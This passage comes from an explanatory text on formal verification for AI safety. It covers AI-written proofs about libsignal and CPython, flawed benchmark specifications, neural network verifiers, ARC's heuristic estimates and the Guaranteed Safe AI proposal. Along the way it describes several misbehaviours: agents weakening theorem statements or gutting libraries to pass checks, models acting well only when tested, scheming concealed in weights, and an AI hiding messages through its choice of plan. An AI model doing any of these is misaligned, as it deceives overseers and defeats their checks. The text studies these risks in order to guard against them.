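Google DeepMind chose a more demanding specification. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents then wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the human-approved specification.

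One of the properties is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, meaning that the conversation can become private again after such a theft, once the two phones exchange fresh keys. Neither property is visible in a single run of the program, because each concerns what an attacker could work out from everything sent over the network. The specification therefore has to define what the attacker can see and do.

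| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | Part of libsignal |
| Property | No crash on any input under 64 megabytes | Secrecy and authentication of messages |
| Source of the specification | Existing tests | An AI agent guided by people |
| Modelled processor | RISC-V | 64-bit ARM |
| Length of the proofs | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |

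Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), they also reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed, each in a separate copy of the code, and the system proved each copy insecure. This is good evidence that the specification is strong enough to exclude some faulty code, because one that was too weak might have let these versions pass.

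People have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties, because the proofs rest on them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a small program that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages, not all of libsignal. The proofs also can't protect a user whose phone runs software that records the screen.

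### Errors in the answer key

Writing a correct specification can be hard even for a very small program. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming exercises. Each exercise has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the English description and prove the two specifications equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification.

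The audit found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Many of the specifications were too permissive, like our first attempt to specify a sorting program.

On its first run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 147 specifications that were judged valid in the audit, but proved only 59 of them equivalent to the reference. It found an error in the reference in 66 of the other cases, and in the remaining 22 its specification and the reference were both defensible readings of the English. Over three rounds of attempts, Claude produced a valid specification for 98.8% of the exercises. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work for evident errors.

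This result suggests that AI will make specifications easier to write, not only proofs. On small exercises, an AI system already writes better specifications than those in the benchmark. But it couldn't reliably guess which interpretation the benchmark's creators intended. When the researchers asked Claude for every admissible interpretation of 105 of the exercises, it wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference. If a description is ambiguous, someone still has to choose what the program should do.

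Comparing two specifications by proof can also fail to reveal that both are useless, because any two specifications that no program could satisfy are equivalent.

### Whether specifications are the easier part

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would soon make formal verification common, and that the challenge would then move to writing specifications.

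Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example of how an AI system can get a formal statement wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers gave a translation system the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system's Lean version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's assumptions are contradictory and anything follows from them, including the false step. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement in ways like this.

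They also describe how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude's model passed every automatic check, but it was essentially a copy of the model in the research paper on which Etcd is based, so any theorem about it would have applied to the paper's model rather than to Etcd itself.

Defenders of verification have two good replies. One is that writing a specification is useful in itself, because it forces people to decide what should happen in unusual cases. The company that develops the Monad blockchain began to formalize a rule about account balances while it was still only a written proposal. Within weeks, before anyone had written the code, the company found a bug, as category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* recounts.

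In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write Lean copies of thousands of functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Trying to prove exact statements about these functions led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that could crash the program or corrupt its memory. But the 613,000 lines of Lean mostly describe what CPython does, including its mistakes. Python has no precise written definition, so in many unusual cases somebody has to decide what the program should do before anyone can prove that it behaves correctly.

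The other reply is that specifications are short. The two conditions for sorting fit on two lines and apply equally to a simple sorting program and a highly optimised one with hundreds of lines. People who know a program well can often name what matters most. When the company Runtime Verification planned to verify part of Binder, which passes messages between programs on Android phones, it first asked Binder's maintainer what would be worth proving. According to the company's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, the maintainer answered that the code must never halt with an error, whatever other programs send it, and that its clean-up must match exactly what it had processed. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype for teams that use coding agents, similarly has people review what the software should do, while a proof checker takes over most of the line-by-line checking.

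How much reading this saves depends on the program. A specification is far shorter than the code when it states a simple relation between input and output. But seL4's specification describes everything the kernel does, and at about 4,900 lines it is more than half as long as the C code. In the Signal project, the trusted lines amount to only 0.4% of the proofs, but there are still 26,000 of them to read. Some of those lines model the processor and can be reused for any other program that runs on it.

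AI has weakened most of the case that De Millo and colleagues made in 1979. Nobody needs to read a long, dull proof if a small kernel can check it, and when a program changes, an AI system can write a new proof. Their point about complicated specifications still holds, as does part of their point about social processes, because people now have to read, discuss and correct specifications much as mathematicians do with proofs. CLEVER's reference specifications were public, but half of them were wrong until somebody reviewed them carefully.

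### Specifying "does no harm"

The successes of 2026 relied on earlier definitions of correct behaviour. The processor and the operating system determine what counts as a crash, and the definition is the same for every program. Cryptographers had spent decades working out what it means for a conversation to be secret. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Engineers had written that standard in the 1990s.

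Nobody has done comparable work for "does no harm". Suppose a hospital wants to prove that an AI system for ordering medicines never harms a patient. A system that never orders anything would satisfy a specification that forbids harmful orders, just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies one that requires only sorted output. If the hospital counts a missing medicine as harm, it has to specify which medicine each patient should get, which is most of what doctors have to decide. It also has to say when side effects are acceptable, since chemotherapy injures nearly everyone who receives it. And it needs a model of how patients respond to drugs, because that determines whether an order does harm.

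Mistakes in a specification of harm would also be harder to find than mistakes in a specification for sorting, which we can test on a list of three numbers. People may disagree about whether an example is harmful, or may recognise a mistake only after it has hurt someone. A capable AI system may find a mistake before people do. In the project with Theorem, an agent could have made its task easy by rewriting a library so that it did nothing and therefore never crashed. The designers penalised changes to the code and checked them all, and they could recognise such a trick because they knew what the libraries were for.

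Proofs that are easy to produce can still help enforce limits that people know how to state. The hospital can require that no order exceeds the maximum dose in a table, that the system never spends more than its budget, and that it sends messages only to hospital staff. Ordinary code can enforce these limits whatever the AI system outputs, and people could verify that code with the methods that worked for the 123 libraries. This would prevent some serious accidents, but a system that can write only to hospital staff can still give a nurse bad advice. A proof that rules this out would have to cover the neural network that writes the messages.

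## Proofs about trained neural networks

The hospital's AI system would write its messages with a neural network, which has much less structure that a proof can use than ordinary code does. Programmers build ordinary software from parts that each have a purpose, such as sorting a list or checking a date. A proof can establish what each part does and then combine the results, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler. A network is also a program, usually a short one, made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Nearly everything the network has learned is in the weights, which training adjusted a little at a time until the outputs were good. Nobody has written down what a particular neuron is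 for, so a proof can't start from its purpose.

Specifications are a problem as well, because nobody can write a formula for "a picture of a stop sign". Researchers usually settle for a property of this form:

for every input x in region R, the output f(x) is in set S

For example, R might contain every image made by changing the brightness of each pixel in one photo of a stop sign by at most 1%, and S might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first. A proof would show that no change within that limit can make the network misclassify the photo. It wouldn't cover a photo of the same sign taken from another angle.

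### Interval bounds

The simplest way to prove such a property is to work out the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network has an input x between −1 and 1. Two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the output subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is always 0. But a program that tracks only ranges calculates that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, and therefore that y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. For y to equal 1, x would have to be 1 for the first neuron and 0 or less for the second. The program doesn't keep track of the fact that both neurons have the same input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but says they work well in practice.

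A better program keeps track of the shared input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The first neuron's value is therefore x/2 + e₁ and the second's is x/2 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are unknown errors between 0 and 1/2. When we subtract, the x/2 terms cancel and leave e₁ − e₂, so y lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Many verifiers describe the possible values this way, as sets called zonotopes. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), zonotopes offer a good compromise between speed and the range of sets they can describe.

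To remove the remaining error, the program splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, both neurons return x, so y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both return 0, so y is 0.

Two cases were enough here because both neurons switch at the same point. In general each neuron switches at a different point, so a network with n ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check individually. Verifiers therefore compute bounds on each neuron's weighted sum first, and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. If a neuron's weighted sum always lies between 2 and 5, for instance, ReLU never changes it, so no split is needed. A small region R leaves fewer neurons to split than a large one, which is why researchers can prove more about tiny changes to an image than about big ones.

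### Aircraft and image classifiers

Until 2017, verifiers that made no simplifying assumptions could handle only 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each. The 45 networks formed a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. Reluplex first looks for a counterexample while allowing some neurons to break the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time, splitting a neuron into cases only occasionally. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

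They also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Unlike the programs in Rice's theorem, these networks always finish, so a verifier could in principle check every combination of cases. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, with neurons acting as "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether any input produces a certain output then means solving the puzzle.

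As with theorems about the difficulty of finding proofs, this is a statement about the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. The competition included 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, and four tools solved them all. It also included 186 problems about ACAS Xu, which originally took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. In 2026 three tools settled each of these within the 116-second limit, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

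The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds like those above with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
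| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A change of up to 1/255 in each pixel doesn't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognisers | 0.5–7.4 million | A tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, doesn't alter the label | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

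The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems, since the transformer benchmark excludes those that a basic method could prove. But transformers' outputs are also harder to bound, because transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

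A verifier is itself a complicated program, so its results are less trustworthy than a proof that a kernel has checked. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools at least once for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But it had received ten penalties elsewhere, and the benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a false report of a proof would probably go unnoticed. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude in two months, came second without a penalty. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

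Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds, so a proved property may not hold in practice. A proof about sorting has the same kind of gap if it ignores the size limit on computer numbers.

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition labels about 84% of small photos in ten categories correctly, while ordinary networks label well over 95% correctly. For 66% of the photos, a verifier can prove that the label is right and stays right under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel. When researchers trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, it labeled 57% of the photos correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label was right and stayed right under such changes for 35%.

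### Language models

Language models are also transformers, but much larger ones. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG16 and almost nine million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Most developers of the leading models of 2026 keep the models' sizes secret. Standard verification software must also fit the weights and the coefficients of its bounds into the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) try to overcome this limit in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* by dividing the work among several processors.

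So far, proofs about language models concern small models, small parts of models or very small regions of possible inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two attention heads in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. Attention heads are parts of a transformer that determine which words it draws on, and earlier researchers had classified both of these as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested 60 sentences, letting each number in the model's representation of a sentence change by up to 0.0005. They could prove that one head kept its strongest attention on the same word for all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head on only one sentence.

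This is a real discovery about GPT-2, since the heads look alike when we examine one input at a time. But by the researchers' calibration, even changes two to four times as large cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the region around each sentence contains no other sentence. Their results for the whole model also rely partly on sampled estimates of the error, which they enlarge by a safety factor.

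Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions that do contain other sentences, made by replacing words with synonyms. They checked the simplified networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model and reveal which "features", such as a topic, are active inside it. They worked with models of up to two billion parameters, but had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle a whole model. In one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be guaranteed to survive a change of wording.

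Better verifiers might not help much, because replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, and if a property is false, a better verifier can only find the counterexample sooner. Even a perfect verifier would need a specification of the messages a hospital's system must never write.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

The verifiers described so far treat the weights only as numbers. If people worked out what the parts of a network do, they could perhaps write proofs that follow those parts, as they do for ordinary programs. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using single-layer transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a list.

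If the lists contain four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the transformer on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but this is impractical for longer lists because there are too many. At the other extreme, we can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% without doing any work. Understanding how the transformer works can help us prove a higher minimum accuracy without checking every list. It finds the largest number by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the one it attends to most. We can therefore prove a minimum accuracy by examining only the 4,096 pairs of numbers and working out the worst list they allow.

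*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn their explanation of a network into a verifier program, which reads the weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. They want the program to run quickly and the guaranteed accuracy to be close to the true one. These aims conflict because a shorter computation has to ignore more details and assume the worst about each. A good explanation eases the conflict by identifying details that can safely be ignored. Gross and colleagues found that they could grade an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy was to the true one.

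The main obstacle to short proofs was a large number of small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and 64 leftover terms each shift that lead up or down by 0.1. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 0.8, and the right answer nearly always wins. But a proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for all 64 reducing the lead, by a total of 6.4. A tighter bound requires examining the terms individually, which makes the proof too long to count as short.

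Later work has stayed with small networks and limited tasks. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) presents a way to turn explanations of a transformer's parts into claims that a solver can check, for tasks with a finite set of inputs.

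### Estimates that assume independence

Gross and colleagues suggested estimating what the small errors typically add up to, rather than the most they could add up to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has worked on this idea since before their paper, and its researcher Mark Xu discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2023). ARC studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that the parts of a calculation are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

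The network that computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows how this works. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each neuron then has an average of 1/4 and a variance, the usual measure of spread, of 5/48. If the neurons were independent, their difference would have an average of 0 and a variance of 5/48 + 5/48 = 10/48. But y is always 0, so the average is right and the variance is wrong. The neurons share an input, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is also 5/48. Including it corrects the variance to 5/48 + 5/48 − 2 × 5/48 = 0.

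The first estimate was defeasible, like the conclusion that Tweety flies. If the bounds had been proved deductively, they would have remained true, and the shared input could only have tightened them.

ARC wants such estimates mainly for disasters too rare to show up in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a report on its work in 2025, describes a hypothetical model whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure this directly, but only about three million to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

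ARC also forbids an estimate from assuming that a network's behaviour on untested inputs resembles its behaviour on tested ones. Suppose an argument from a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A tester would conclude that the average is about 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimate rises only by the contribution of those 100 inputs, which is negligible if there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, until someone supplies a structural reason why the others should also give 1. The rule makes sense for a model that might recognise tests and behave well only during them, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. Yudkowsky distrusted tests of a superintelligent system for a similar reason.

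Random testing is still hard to beat. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimate of a network's average output is typically off by a hundredth of the outputs' standard deviation. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm do at least as well as random testing in the same time without breaking the rule. Since an explanation could simply contain the answer to a question, the final version of the conjecture requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. Unlike in the work on compact proofs, people don't need to understand the explanation.

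In 2025 ARC found a suitable algorithm for networks with random weights. It starts with the averages, variances and covariances of the inputs, and similar quantities for larger groups of inputs, then estimates the same quantities for each layer in turn. In tests it was competitive with random sampling, though ARC had only a sketch of a proof that it always would be. One of ARC's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that by 2026 it had methods that often far outperform sampling. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

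A network with random weights does nothing useful, however. A model gets its abilities, and any dangerous behavior, from training. The most realistic case in ARC's 2025 report was a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained, and ARC had only partly solved it. ARC's researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe the structure that training adds, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

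There may also be a barrier in principle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If something were hidden in a network's weights this way, studying the finished network wouldn't reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of limited length has to leave out most of what doesn't affect a model's performance, but must not leave out scheming, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. A researcher who has since returned to ARC replied there that it has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had a year earlier.

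### Continuing the logical approach or giving it up

ARC's research continues one part of the logical approach. Soares wanted a theory of how to reason about facts that follow from what we know but take too long to work out. A network's average output is one such fact, because the weights determine it but nobody can run every input. Christiano was already working with MIRI on probabilities for mathematical statements in 2013. ARC's estimators also resemble deduction, because they work from the network's structure rather than a record of good behaviour, and ARC tries to prove theorems about their average accuracy.

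A heuristic argument gives weaker assurance about a particular model than a proof does, though. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million. Suppose we are 99% sure that they are independent and think that otherwise they always occur together. The probability of catastrophe is then about 1% of one in a million, or 10⁻⁸, which is ten billion times the original estimate. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the conditions aren't independent, and no kernel can check whether they are. A proof has doubtful assumptions too, but independence is an assumption about the model itself, which is what people wanted to check.

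The retreat is reasonable for today's large models. Most successes of network verification involve either very small networks, such as the 13,000-parameter networks in ACAS Xu, or tiny changes to an input, and nobody has a realistic plan for proving that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters will behave well on every prompt. But proof is still useful when designers can choose the network. They can use a small one like those in ACAS Xu for a critical decision and train it to be easier to verify. Researchers have also begun to certify networks whose weights a language model writes directly from a specification (*Spec2Weights*, 2026). Designers who need a large model can treat it as a black box and try to prove that an outside check will stop any unsafe action it proposes.

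## World models and proofs that an agent acts safely

Suppose a neural network too large to verify drives a robot around a warehouse. A separate program can still keep the robot from hitting people by blocking any speed it can't prove safe. Each proof depends on how hard the robot can brake and how close to a person is too close, and nobody can get either fact by studying the network's weights.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to put checks of this kind around advanced AI systems. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

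1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
3. A verifier issues a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system, because it will meet situations its testers never tried and may behave differently when it recognises a test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models more than using proofs, since bridge builders rely on calculations with generous safety margins and rarely prove anything formally.

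The paper ranks the options for each of the three parts by how rigorous they are. The table shows the least rigorous option, the most rigorous, and one in between.

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training | A model of causes that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
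| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No measurable guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

A certificate doesn't have to show that failure is impossible. It can instead prove that the probability of failure is below some number.

### A robot that must stop in time

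The warehouse robot brakes at 2 m/s². A person is standing 4.5 metres ahead, and the specification requires the robot to stop at least 0.5 metres away, so it has 4 metres to stop in. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The verifier therefore checks that v²/4 ≤ 4, which means a speed of at most 4 m/s. It approves 4 m/s and rejects 4.5 m/s, at which the robot would need just over 5 metres.

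Now suppose someone has mopped the floor, and the wet surface halves the braking rate to 1 m/s². At 4 m/s the robot needs 16/2 = 8 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 2.6 m/s. The proof was valid, because a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² does stop in time, but the world model had the wrong braking rate for a wet floor.

We can repair the model by assuming only that the braking rate is between 1 and 2 m/s². The stopping distance is longest at the lowest rate, so the verifier requires v²/2 ≤ 4, or a speed of at most 2.83 m/s. The robot is now safe on both floors, but it has to go 29% slower even when the floor is dry.

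The person may also move. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing everything they might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold in every case. If the person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, they could come 1.5 × v/a metres closer while the robot brakes.

| What the model assumes | Room the robot needs | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at exactly 2 m/s², person stands still | v²/4 | 4 m/s |
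| Braking between 1 and 2 m/s², person stands still | v²/2 | 2.83 m/s |
| Braking between 1 and 2 m/s², person may walk | v²/2 + 1.5v | 1.70 m/s |
| Braking between 0.5 and 2 m/s², person may walk | v² + 3v | 1 m/s |

Each row is safe in more situations than the row above it, but slower. A model that allowed for a floor with no grip would never let the robot move. It is therefore much harder to write a model with bounds tight enough for the machine to be useful than one whose bounds are merely true, which is easy.

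A certificate for the second row can be very short. It uses a margin, which is the robot's distance from the person minus v²/2. While the robot brakes, the distance shrinks by v metres per second. Since the braking rate is at least 1 m/s², v²/2 shrinks at least as fast, so the margin never falls. When the robot stops, v²/2 is zero and the margin equals the distance. So if the margin is at least 0.5 when braking starts, the robot stops at least 0.5 metres away.

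Anyone can check this argument, no matter who found the formula for the margin. For complicated machines, the formula is hard to find. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann wants to train AI systems to look for such formulas and have a small trusted program check them.

### Certifying the action and ignoring the AI

These calculations don't involve the neural network. The robot stops in time whether the network's request for 2.5 m/s came from an understanding of the danger or from an accident of training. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow the AI to remain a black box. They suggest that a readable world model will often be easier to build than a readable AI, much as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. The arrangement also avoids the difficulty with Löb's theorem, because the verifier is outside the AI and the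 AI never has to establish that its own later proofs can be trusted.

Adding a simple backup controller, a common design in control engineering, means the verifier doesn't have to predict the whole working day. In the warehouse, the backup just applies the brakes. The network may choose any action, as long as the verifier can prove that the backup could still stop the robot safely after the next step or two. Dalrymple and colleagues would also add a monitor that compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and switches control to the backup when they disagree. On the wet floor, a monitor would help only if it detected the poor grip before an emergency, for example because the robot tested its brakes lightly every few minutes.

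The certificate assumes that the world model is correct, so any doubt about the model is also doubt about the certificate. Small doubts add up over many decisions, as they do over many changes when an AI keeps rewriting its own code. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, and the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong at each, the probability of safety that can be guaranteed over a year of continuous work is only about 73%.

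An untrusted AI could also do harm while staying within the rules. If a thousand delivery plans all meet the safety specification, the AI could send a hidden message to another system through its choice of plan. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can decide only whether to supply that solution. This works for finding the cheapest route between two towns, if there are no ties, but a program or an engineering design almost never has a single right answer. The fallback is to limit how many acceptable solutions the AI may choose from, which limits how much information it can hide in its choice.

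### Whether proof is the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim a year earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that humanity can control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, only if it builds AGI and the surrounding infrastructure to meet proven specifications. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

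1. If a safety property of a system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
3. A clever opponent can manipulate every other kind of evidence that a system is safe.
4. People therefore need infrastructure that comes with explicit, machine-checked proofs of safety.

In their plan, powerful computers would run only programs that carry such proofs. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. Machines that make DNA, drones or computer chips would check for a proof before each dangerous action, so a terrorist who wanted to release a new virus would be refused at every stage.

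The first premise comes from the completeness of logic, which means that every valid argument has a derivation. If safety doesn't follow from a description of a machine, some situation that fits the description is unsafe, but the real machine may be unable to get into that situation. For example, a description of a robot that leaves out its brakes doesn't imply that the robot can stop, even if the brakes are good. If the description is complete, as it can be for the code of a finite computer, a proof of any true safety property exists in principle but may be far too long to find. So failing to find a proof doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

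Omohundro later commented that a complex system without a proof of safety is very probably unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find its weaknesses. This is convincing for software, because Claude found hundreds of bugs in widely used libraries when it tried to prove that they never crash.

Tegmark and Omohundro also state their conclusion with varying strength. In one place they call their approach probably the only way to avoid existential risk, and in another the only guaranteed solution. The second claim is nearly true by definition, since little besides a proof would count as a guarantee. It leaves open whether people could be safe enough without a guarantee, as they are on most bridges. In the 2024 paper, which they co-wrote with others, both men make a more modest case. They call for a portfolio of methods and accept that their own may not be the only route to measurable guarantees.

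### Models of people and of biology

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), *Formal Verification is Overrated*, as the two most substantial critiques. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a testing tool that about a million programmers use. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates in AI safety claim too much for it.

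Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols. Engineers formally verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed. They didn't prove that the spacecraft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program.

Defenders answer that a model can be true without being exact. A model may give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, just as the robot's model gives only a range for its brakes. They also point to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to simulate, so the robot's makers represented it with three extra springs. The robot beat every beginner it played and about half of the intermediate players. This is good evidence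 that simple models can support skilled behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can support guarantees, since nobody had proved a limit on the error that the springs introduce.

Omohundro has a better answer, which is that engineers can change their surroundings so that a simple model works. Chip designers follow rules that keep their circuits within the range where simple models work. A warehouse owner can similarly keep the floor dry and put up a fence, and then the second row of the table is enough. But this works only where people control the surroundings.

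Living things are harder to simplify. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design should refuse to make anything that isn't "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because we don't yet know what much of our genetic material does. According to Dickson, predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule.

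The defenders offer two ways to reduce what a proof must show. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes one, which is to check every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair could help it get into a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, a drawback similar to the robot's lower speed. It would miss other dangers, such as a gene that lets harmless bacteria make a poison.

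Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to judge which DNA is safe. A board of experts would list the approved sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. This goal is realistic and would stop an AI from ordering smallpox. But it is a much smaller claim than the 2023 wording suggested, because the board now judges which sequences are safe and no proof covers its mistakes.

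Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. The warehouse model could reasonably let the person walk in any direction, because walking is slow compared with braking. But if an AI writes an email and the model allows every possible response from the reader, the verifier could not approve any email, because a reader might always act on it in a harmful way. To do better, the verifier would need a model that predicts people accurately, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would itself be an AGI.

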